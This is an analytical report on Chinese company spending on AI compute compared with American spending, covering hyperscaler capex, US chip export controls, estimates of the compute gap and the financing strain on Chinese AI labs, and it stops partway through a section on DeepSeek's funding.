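# Chinese State and Corporate Spending on Frontier AI Compute

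## What Chinese companies spend on AI compute, and how it compares with American spending

Chinese companies train AI models that rank not far behind the best American ones, on much smaller budgets. They are roughly doubling their spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, but will still spend only about a fifth as much as American companies, or slightly less. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a briefing from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models lag the leading American ones by about seven months.

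Whether they can stay that close depends partly on whether Chinese companies, or the Chinese state, will pay for the largest training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the largest runs for frontier models (the most capable in the world at a given time) occupy tens of thousands of chips or more for months. Chinese spending has so far been far lower than American spending, and analysts disagree about why. Some blame American export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and leave companies with money but not enough chips to buy. Others think the companies are short of money. Still others point to the state, which could make up some of the difference but would rather fund chip production and the spread of AI through the wider economy.

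If chips are the bottleneck, spending should jump as soon as more chips become available. If finance is the bottleneck, companies would be unable to pay for the extra chips. If spending depends on what Beijing prefers, the accounts of private companies are only part of the evidence. The spending record that these three explanations try to account for is messier than the headline numbers suggest.

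### Capex as a measure

Nearly all the figures are for capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers and data centres. Capex buys AI compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, companies such as Alibaba or Amazon that run very large data centres and rent out computing power.

Capex is at best an indirect guide to what anyone would pay for one enormous training run, because chips are reusable. A company can train a model on them for a few months, then spend years using them for inference (running the finished model for users) or renting them out. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, made very large compute purchases in the September quarter of 2026. Tencent says the compute goes to upgrades of its Hy models, inference for its office assistant WorkBuddy, AI features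 in its other products and outside cloud customers, according to Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). Only the Hy upgrades sound like training runs. WorkBuddy alone has more than ten million daily users, who use over 100 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, talks about compute in a similar way. According to Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, its chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called compute an asset-heavy business in which capex has to come before growth, and he expects to earn the money back within three years. That is a good reason to buy chips, but not a particular reason to devote them to one giant model.

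Capex also covers more than chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earmarked only half of its preliminary 2026 budget for AI chips, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Tencent's capex includes land use rights, offices and intellectual property.

Rising prices further complicate the spending figures. *阿里最新财报* (Chen, 2026), a report on Alibaba's September-quarter results, lists the company's reasons for its higher capex: faster expansion of computing capacity, more expensive chip components, additional ordinary processors (CPUs) to serve AI agents, and the timing of purchases. Chinese trade data suggest that the price effect is large. BOFIT's figures show that between January and July 2026 the value of China's integrated-circuit imports rose 58 per cent while the volume rose about 8 per cent, so the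 average price rose some 46 per cent. These figures cover chips of every kind, and part of the price increase may reflect a shift towards better ones. Still, some of the growth in Chinese capex surely comes from paying more for the same hardware, especially memory.

Capex can also leave out AI spending. *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, identifies about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in Tencent's June quarter. These are recorded in operating cash flow instead of capex, and are close in size to the company's capex. American capex can leave out data centres that companies lease instead of buying. The credit-rating firm Moody's puts the data-centre lease commitments of the six largest American hyperscalers at about $1.2 trillion, according to Caixin Global (2026).

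So capex gives a rough idea of how large a run a company could attempt. Whether it would attempt one is a separate matter.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba made the best-known Chinese commitment in February 2025, when it pledged 380 billion yuan (about $57 billion at the late-2026 exchange rate) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That was more than it had spent on them in the previous decade.

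Alibaba has spent faster than its pledge required. Its capex was 126 billion yuan in the financial year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before. It then spent 67.7 billion in the June quarter, up 75 per cent on a year earlier, as TechNode's *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) reported, and 50.5 billion in the September quarter, up 60 per cent. That brings the total to about 244 billion yuan in six quarters, or 64 per cent of the pledge in half of its three-year term. At the pace of either recent quarter, Alibaba would spend the remaining 136 billion in two or three more quarters.

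The 244 billion yuan is capex for the whole Alibaba group, which also runs supermarkets and a logistics arm, so some of it went to things other than AI and cloud. Even if that share was a fifth, Alibaba would have spent about 195 billion yuan on AI and cloud, or 51 per cent of the pledge, and would still be on schedule.

The drop of a quarter between June and September is probably less alarming than it looks. Wang (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, argues that chips are delivered and recorded in the accounts in uneven batches, so a three-month change is weak evidence that Alibaba has changed its plans. Wu has said that 2027 and the first half of 2028 will be the company's heaviest period of investment, but he warned on the same call that Alibaba might cut its long-term compute target.

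Tencent's record is far more erratic. These are its capex figures by quarter, as Tencent reported them in its results:

| Quarter ending | Capex (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 36.6 |
| March 2025 | 27.5 |
| June 2025 | 19.1 |
| September 2025 | 13.0 |
| December 2025 | 19.6 |
| March 2026 | 31.9 |
| June 2026 | 52.8 |
| September 2026 | 81.4 |

Tencent's capital expenditure rose slightly in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan from 76.8 billion in 2024, although people often describe 2025 as the year it cut back. Its quarterly spending did fall, by nearly two thirds between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2025, which Rhodium Group attributes to difficulty in getting AI chips. In the September quarter of 2026 alone, Tencent spent more than in the whole of 2025. The widely reported year-on-year increase of 527 per cent is measured from that low point. Compared with the earlier peak, in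 the December quarter of 2024, spending slightly more than doubled.

Sources give conflicting figures for Tencent's spending because some report capex and others report the cash paid for capex during the quarter. For the June quarter, Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) gives capex of 52.8 billion yuan, while the accompanying press release, Tencent (2026), also gives cash payments of 59.3 billion. For the September quarter, Wang and others cite 65 billion, which is cash paid, while Tencent's results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), give capex of 81.4 billion. The two measures differ partly because Tencent typically pays its server suppliers after a delay of about 60 days, as its management explained a year earlier, according to Tiger Brokers' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*.

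ByteDance's spending is even less certain, because the company is private and what outsiders know about its capex comes from unnamed people talking to journalists. Estimates differ even for 2025. The Technology Express' *ByteDance will spend $23 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026* puts that year's spending at roughly 150 billion yuan, while AESOP Academy (2026), relaying Bloomberg, gives roughly $25 billion, which is closer to 170 billion yuan.

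ByteDance's reported spending plan for 2026 has risen with each new report. In December 2025, *ByteDance plans to spend $23b towards AI infrastructure in 2026* relayed a Financial Times figure of 160 billion yuan, which Reuters could not verify. On 9 May 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) put the plan at more than 200 billion yuan, according to two people who spoke to the South China Morning Post. One of them said that the company was more committed to AI and that memory chips had become more expensive. On 27 May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering spending as much as $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan.

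The last two reports appeared only eighteen days apart. It seems likelier that their sources meant different things, a working budget in one case and the top of a range in the other, than that the plan more than doubled in that time. Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance was "considering" an increase and "discussing" sums of "as much as" $70 billion, which fits this reading. The figure is best taken as a ceiling, but it does suggest that ByteDance is more willing to spend than the December plan indicated. Bloomberg's sources said the company would cover much of it from the roughly $50 billion of profit it made in 2025.

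### The national totals

Forecasters have totaled the companies' spending in different ways. The main estimates come from Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025), Rhodium's September 2026 study, and the Moody's report that Caixin covered.

| Forecaster | Whose capex | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | American figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, November 2025 | "Top internet firms" | – | over $70bn | – | $350–470bn (implied) |
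| Rhodium Group, September 2026 | Hyperscalers, Huawei, telecom operators, AI labs, data-centre operators | 459bn yuan (implied) | 932bn yuan ($139bn), up 103% | over 1.2tn yuan ($193bn) | about $800bn |
| Moody's, via Caixin Global | "Leading technology companies" | about $65bn | $140–165bn | $140–165bn | over $785bn |

The Rhodium and Moody's totals for 2026 are close, but it is unclear exactly which companies they cover. Rhodium surveyed 13 firms: Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom; the AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators. ByteDance is not on the list, yet Rhodium says its upgraded plan contributes more than any other to this year's growth, so the 932 billion must include some figure for it.

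Rhodium probably used a figure for ByteDance well above 200 billion yuan. A rise from 150 to 200 billion would add 50 billion, and Tencent's capex had already grown by 38 billion in the first half of the year, with orders still climbing. Rhodium could hardly have called ByteDance the largest contributor on that basis. The ByteDance figure is a weak point in Rhodium's total. The two May reports differ by about 270 billion yuan, or 29 per cent of that total, and both rely on a handful of anonymous sources.

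Caixin doesn't list the companies included in the Moody's range, and gives only the June-quarter results of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as examples. The range must include others, because those three together spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, by Rhodium's count, and would need to spend more than 700 billion in the second half to reach even the bottom of it. ByteDance is therefore almost certainly included. It is unclear whether the telecom operators are, though "technology companies" would be an unusual term for them.

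In November 2025 Goldman forecast that China's top internet firms would invest a little over $70 billion in 2026. Later totals are higher partly because they cover different companies, since Rhodium includes Huawei and the telecom operators. But Goldman's forecast was too low even for the internet firms alone. Tencent's capex for the first nine months of 2026 and Alibaba's for the June and September quarters come to about $42 billion. Adding $30 billion for ByteDance, the lower of its two May figures, brings the sum above $70 billion. That excludes Baidu, Alibaba's March quarter and whatever Alibaba and Tencent spend in the last three months of the year. Goldman's forecast for 2025 may have been too high. It expected Chinese cloud companies to raise capex by around 65 per cent, while Rhodium puts that year's growth at 33 per cent for its own group of firms.

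Chinese spending far exceeded Goldman's forecast but barely rose as a share of American spending. Goldman had put the Chinese sum at 15 to 20 per cent of what American hyperscalers would spend, which implies an American total of $350–470 billion. Spending on both sides then roughly doubled. The ratio is 17 per cent in Rhodium's 2026 figures and 18 to 21 per cent in those from Moody's.

BOFIT cites a Rhodium estimate of a wider gap, in which American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese firms did in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the other totals. Ten times Rhodium's implied Chinese figure for 2025 would be more than $650 billion, far above Goldman's late-2025 forecast of American spending in 2026. The tenfold estimate probably counts Chinese investment more narrowly, so comparing it with this year's 17 per cent is not good evidence that China is catching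 up fast.

By Rhodium's numbers, the gap between American and Chinese spending is about $660 billion in 2026. In the June quarter, Google's parent Alphabet spent $44.9 billion, Microsoft $31.9 billion and Meta $31.1 billion, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent just under $20 billion. If ByteDance spends its full $70 billion, that would still be only about half of the $130–145 billion that Meta plans for the year.

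Moody's expects Chinese capex to stay in the same range of $140–165 billion in 2027 while the American total approaches $1 trillion, lowering the ratio of Chinese to American capex to between 14 and 17 per cent. Rhodium instead expects Chinese capex to grow another 39 per cent, which would keep the ratio at around 19 per cent if the American total reaches $1 trillion. Rhodium published its forecast in September, two months before Alibaba's warning about its long-term target, so the forecast may already be a little high.

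The gap in spending can be wider or narrower than the gap in AI processing capacity. At the end of 2025 the United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Caixin. China thus had more than half the American capacity while spending about a fifth as much. This is partly because the capacity figures include data centres of every age and purpose, whereas spending is measured over a set period. It is also partly because land and construction are cheaper in China, and each megawatt costs less to build. But gigawatts measure electrical power, and the amount of AI compute that power supports depends on the chips installed.

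## The case that access to chips sets the limit

Analysts who attribute the spending gap to chips think Chinese companies have customers for far more AI compute and would buy it if they could get good chips. Rhodium Group says chip shortages have limited China's AI capex, though it also partly blames finance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that the shortage will get worse, because Chinese demand for compute is growing exponentially and domestic factories cannot keep up.

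Chip quality matters more for training than for inference. The chips in a large training run have to work together, so limited memory, slow connections or unreliable software can hold back the whole run. Inference breaks up into many small jobs, which weaker chips can handle. So a company can have enough chips to serve its users and still be unable to train the model it wants.

### The routes to compute

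A Chinese company can legally get advanced compute by buying Nvidia chips under an American licence, by renting time on chips in a data centre abroad (remote access), or by buying domestic chips. American controls affect all three.

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added to the restrictions with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

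Licensed sales became easier in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China. The most important of these chips is Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer new. The rule's conditions are fairly tight. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what has been shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so the ceiling for the H200 will stop rising once those customers stop buying it.

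Remote access was open because the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could not avoid the controls by owning chips abroad, because their foreign subsidiaries need licences too, according to May 2026 guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But they could rent chips from other companies. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company with chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. Rent usually counts as an operating cost, so the capex figures miss much of this compute.

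Chinese companies don't need an American licence to buy domestic chips, but the controls on chipmaking tools make those chips more expensive to produce in bulk. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the chips' software is buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and to train on domestic ones at extra cost when they have to.

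### Spending and chip supply in 2025 and 2026

The fall in Tencent's capex during 2025 is better evidence of a chip shortage when compared with Alibaba's capex, which kept growing. Both companies wanted to expand in AI, but Alibaba makes its own chips and, according to Rhodium Group, had greater access to overseas data centres. Still, this compares only two companies, and Tencent gave the impression at the time that it had enough chips. Tiger Brokers' report on its 2025 earnings call had "sufficient GPU reserves" in the title. Tencent may have been reassuring investors, or it may have been in less of a hurry to expand.

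Rhodium links faster spending in 2026 to higher output from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and to easier access to H200s. The timing suggests that H200s explain only the later part of the increase, since shipments began in August, after Tencent's capex had risen for three straight quarters. Domestic chips and higher prices probably account for more of the earlier rise. Tencent's capex in the September quarter was then almost 50% above the 55.4 billion yuan forecast in Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Bulk deliveries of H200s would help explain a gap that large, though Tencent does not break down its purchases by chip.

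None of this shows which is the cause and which is the effect, since SMIC may have made more chips because its customers ordered more. A sudden change in supply unrelated to Chinese demand is a better test, and the US government caused one in November 2026.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo.

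The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Frontier training runs use clusters far above the threshold. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance can still rent chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but it needs a licence to train a large language model on them.

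The bureau also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer's ultimate parent is American and the exporter meets reporting requirements. It made it harder for Chinese-owned chip designers to use advanced factories in third countries. The bureau will review licence applications for data centres serving Chinese companies case by case, so how much compute the rules cut off depends on how many licences it grants.

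According to its text, the rule took effect on publication, on 19 November. Only data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported the 90-day period for data centres already serving Chinese customers, whereas the Associated Press wrote on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately.

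On Alibaba's earnings call the same day, chief executive Wu Yongming said that changes in compute policy around the world would affect the company's data-centre plans, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Alibaba had aimed for more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, equal to about 70 per cent of China's total at the end of 2025. Wu said that this target might come down and that capital spending might fall somewhat, while Alibaba put more into domestic compute.

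He also forecast cloud revenue growth of 30 to 45 per cent for the financial year starting in April 2027, and Rao reports that he tied the figure to the new controls and to uncertain supply. Wang gives the previous forecast as 50 per cent. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* describes the target as "remaining" at 30 to 45 per cent, but Caixin also reports a cut, and an analyst on the call asked whether Alibaba could still exceed 50 per cent. Alibaba's cloud revenue had just grown 53 per cent in a quarter. A company with that much demand does not normally plan for slower growth, so the lower forecast is some of the best evidence that access to chips sets the limit.

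Wu's statement is not conclusive. It is easier for a company to blame Washington for a lower forecast than to blame its own management, and Wu said only that the long-term plan might shrink, not that Alibaba would invest less in 2027.

Tencent's response fits the theory less well. A day before Alibaba's call, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the restrictions had reduced the advanced compute available to Chinese companies, whether they rented or built it overseas. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer to release. Yet Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that the company expects to keep spending at around its peak rate. It has signed long-term contracts, equipment prices are high, and it is still adding domestic chips, which it says can handle inference well.

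### Estimates of the compute gap

Most of the detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* collects several of them, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* covers chip ownership, and *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The estimates often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing speed of a single Nvidia H100. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the conversion uses a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. It therefore leaves out memory and networking, and overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either.

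| Estimate by Epoch AI | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | October 2026 | Customs records and domestic production | US 72%, China about 10% |
| Compute owned by Chinese companies | End of 2025 | Purchases of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips | Just over 5% of the world total |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | April 2026 | Evidence of diversion and resale | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |
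| Huawei's 2026 output of AI compute | September 2026 | Forecast of memory supply and chip performance | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Horinger's computing capacity | November 2026 | Satellite images, cooling model, company disclosures | 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest |

The two estimates of China's share differ by a factor of two, partly because one counts chips by destination country and the other by buyer. Neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By the higher estimate, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022.

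Smuggling is a big source of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. One estimate used allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, adjusted for false and missing reports. The other used sellers of smuggled chips inside China. The two estimates overlap, but the top of the combined range is more than five times the bottom. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute, which implies a national total of about two million H100-equivalents.

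An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so licensed exports of three million H200s, which the Council on Foreign Relations considers possible for 2026, would more than double China's stock. The Council estimates that Chinese factories could not produce that much compute until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate, since a hundredfold rise from just 1 per cent of Nvidia's present output would equal that output.

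Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia, producing about 1 per cent as much compute in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, giving it about a hundredfold lead. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

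The largest training runs depend on how much compute a company can gather for one job. The largest run in a summary by Epoch AI trained Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster of Nvidia chips, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would need about six months to match that run, and Colossus 2 would need about two weeks.

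Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the biggest runs of late 2026 are probably several times larger than Grok 4's. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would occupy Horinger for two and a half years. Horinger alone is too small for such a run, though a Chinese developer could link several sites or use Nvidia chips.

Specialist AI labs have fewer resources than the hyperscalers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

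### From a spending gap to a compute gap

The spending gap understates the compute gap if Chinese companies get less for their money. Rhodium's 2026 spending figure for China, $139 billion, is 17 per cent of its figure for the United States, so if a dollar bought the same compute in both countries, the compute gap would be a little under six to one.

A dollar buys less computing power when spent on Chinese chips, though how much less is uncertain. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong forum discussion, puts Huawei's CloudMatrix system at about half the cost-efficiency of the hardware available to American companies. The estimate is informal and not recent, but it is good enough for a rough calculation.

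If half of the Chinese money goes on domestic systems, the $139 billion buys as much compute as $104 billion would in America, or 13 per cent of the American total, and the gap widens to nearly eight to one. If all of it goes on domestic systems, the gap is between eleven and twelve to one, or 23 to one if those systems are only a quarter as cost-efficient.

The calculation treats imported chips as equal in value to the newest American systems, which overstates China's compute when the import is an H200. Cheaper land and construction in China bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The calculation still shows how controls can reduce compute without reducing capex. At the same level of spending, moving from half domestic systems to all domestic systems would cut the compute China adds by a third.

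### Objections to the chip explanation

Chinese regulators have caused some of the shortage by discouraging companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. A company's accounts look the same whether it held back from buying those chips or could not get a licence. American controls are therefore not the only cause of low spending, and lifting them would not necessarily let companies buy all the chips they want.

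Domestic supply is also improving, at least according to the companies. Wu says it is developing faster than Alibaba expected. Wang reports that T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, plans to start mass production in early 2027 of the Zhenwu V900, a chip with three times the computing performance of the current M890. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, and Wu expects them to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. He thinks T-Head will probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027.

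If he is right, the chip constraint could ease within a couple of years. Yicai Global reports that he expects cloud growth to pass 50 per cent again in the second half of 2028. But Alibaba is preparing to list T-Head publicly, which gives him an incentive to be optimistic. Epoch's more pessimistic forecast is about Huawei, but T-Head may well face the same shortages of memory and factory capacity.

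The controls may raise Chinese spending by forcing companies to pay for a second supply chain. Tencent's managers expect the latest restrictions to speed up construction of that supply chain, Eastmoney reports. Caixin writes that Alibaba is considering a smaller data-centre target but will invest heavily in expanding T-Head's production, so its total spending could rise or fall. If it rises, some of the extra money will go on making chips that Alibaba might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, so higher capex would be weak evidence that the chip shortage was over.

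## The case that finance sets the limit

Logan Wright, co-author of Rhodium Group's study of Chinese AI financing, told the New York Times that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip shortages (reported in Stan, 2026, *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*).

The argument is that AI models earn little in China, so companies buy chips with profits from older businesses, mainly advertising and e-commerce. Those profits no longer cover the bill, so further growth in spending depends on money from banks and shareholders.

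### What the models earn

Rhodium Group puts the combined annual recurring revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion. That is 7.7 per cent of the $139 billion it forecasts for Chinese AI capex this year. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a Chinese digest of the study, attributes about $4 billion of the revenue to ByteDance, $2.4 billion to Alibaba, $1 billion to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), $0.8 billion to MiniMax and $0.5 billion to DeepSeek. OpenAI has $40 billion and Anthropic $65 billion, together about ten times the total for the Chinese industry.

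The 7.7 per cent figure overstates the shortfall, because chips last for several years and many of them run advertising systems and cloud services whose revenue is not counted. Revenue from American models doesn't cover spending on American data centres either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion is about 13 per cent of this year's American capex of roughly $800 billion. That share is still well above the Chinese one, and it excludes revenue from Google and every other American developer.

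Revenue is low partly because Chinese consumers expect software to be free. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million users a day but takes in less than a million yuan a day, mostly in e-commerce commissions. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, earns an estimated billion yuan a day from advertising, or more than one yuan per user. Most of ByteDance's $4 billion must therefore come from sources other than Doubao, probably from selling model access to businesses.

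Businesses don't pay much either. Huxiu cites estimates that a standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, even after this year's price rises, and $2 to $4 on the top Claude models. Most Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make them work, so anyone with enough chips can run a model and undercut its maker. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.3 Flash in August. Stan reports that by November about 20 other providers were selling access for less than Zhipu charged. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's from 25 to 18 per cent.

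Even a company as large as Alibaba has been losing money on its AI lab and apps. They brought in 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter and lost 10.5 billion, according to Rao, so they spent more than three yuan for every yuan they earned. The loss was down from 13.9 billion a quarter earlier. Alibaba's cloud business is profitable. Its margin (before interest, tax and some other items) was about 14 per cent in the September quarter, up from around 10 per cent in the first half of the year, and Wu Yongming is aiming for 20 per cent.

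Selling to foreign customers is one way for Chinese labs to ease their financial constraints. Moonshot has earned more than half its revenue abroad since late 2025, and MiniMax earned 61 per cent of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. These sales make the labs less dependent on Chinese consumers but more exposed to decisions by foreign governments.

### Cash flow and outside money

The biggest companies depend far more on their older businesses than on model revenue. In 2025, the hyperscalers got 57 per cent of their revenue from activities tied to Chinese consumption, such as e-commerce, entertainment and advertising. Consumption is now slowing, and the profit of Alibaba's e-commerce group fell by 44 per cent in the financial year to March 2026, partly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

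Free cash flow, the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex, shows the financial strain. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Most of the figures below come from Rhodium Group, and the last row comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

| | China | United States |
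|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow of the largest companies, 2025 | 170bn yuan ($25bn) | $191bn |
| The same, first half of 2026 | −16bn yuan (−$2bn) | $14bn |
| Their main outside money | Bank loans and shares | Long-term bonds |
| Interest on long-term debt | About 2.6–2.8% | About 4.4% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn |

The Chinese cash-flow figures cover Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and the American ones cover Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Without Tencent's 51 billion yuan of AI prepayments in the June quarter, the three Chinese companies would have had positive combined free cash flow of about 35 billion yuan. Tencent has still paid that money, but the prepayments suggest that it was rushing to secure supplies rather than running out of cash.

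Alibaba is under more pressure. Its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. In August it sold HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion) of new shares, roughly matching its capex in the June quarter. It says all of the proceeds will go into AI, mainly infrastructure.

American companies have covered the same shortfall by issuing bonds. The five in the table raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, more than Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure all year. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by the Bank for International Settlements, describes corporate bonds as the hyperscalers' main source of financing.

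Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have sold about 30 billion yuan of bonds in Hong Kong, going by the issues listed in Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giants Speed Up Issuance of Dim Sum Bonds*. That is small next to their capex, but it makes Rhodium's claim that Chinese AI companies have not yet turned to bonds slightly too strong. The companies prefer bank loans partly because banks ask for less disclosure and like data centres as collateral.

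Smaller operators often get funding from leasing companies, which can be riskier. Finance leases helped fund 54 per cent of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026. When a Sichuan company that had funded its chips this way went bankrupt, 15 leasing firms took losses.

### The labs and the stock market

Independent labs have neither a profitable shopping business nor much that a bank would accept as collateral, so they depend on investors. According to Stanford's figures, private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was 23 times the Chinese level, although the figures probably understate the Chinese total because they leave out state funds. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, cites a smaller gap, with American AI companies raising over $380 billion of venture funding between 2023 and 2026 and Chinese start-ups barely a tenth of that. Yap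 runs the Asian arm of a financing company, so he has an interest in saying that start-ups need new kinds of funding. By either estimate, the gap in private investment is wider than the roughly sixfold gap in capex.

Four Chinese labs, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, nonetheless raised 179 billion yuan from private investors and share sales in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion in all of 2025. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August.

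Then Chinese technology shares crashed. By late October, the STAR 50, an index of leading AI and chip companies in Shanghai, had fallen 40 per cent in under four months, losing some $480 billion of market value, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). By 20 November it was 43 per cent below its late-July level. In October it still traded at around 100 times earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100, so it may fall further. A fund manager in Hong Kong expects the crash to stop many companies from listing.

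The American lab Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its November listing, according to Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. That is about three times what the four Chinese labs raised in eight months. Yet one of those four raised its largest sum ever in the middle of the crash.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek long did without outside investors because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded its research with trading profits from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also runs. It completed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) lists the investors. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, roughly two fifths of the total, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates 5 billion. The online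 companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital invested about 3 billion each, and two smaller investors 1.5 billion each.

Liang spoke to potential investors for nearly four hours in May, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine (Feng, 2026), but the Chinese press and the New York Times have both drawn on it.
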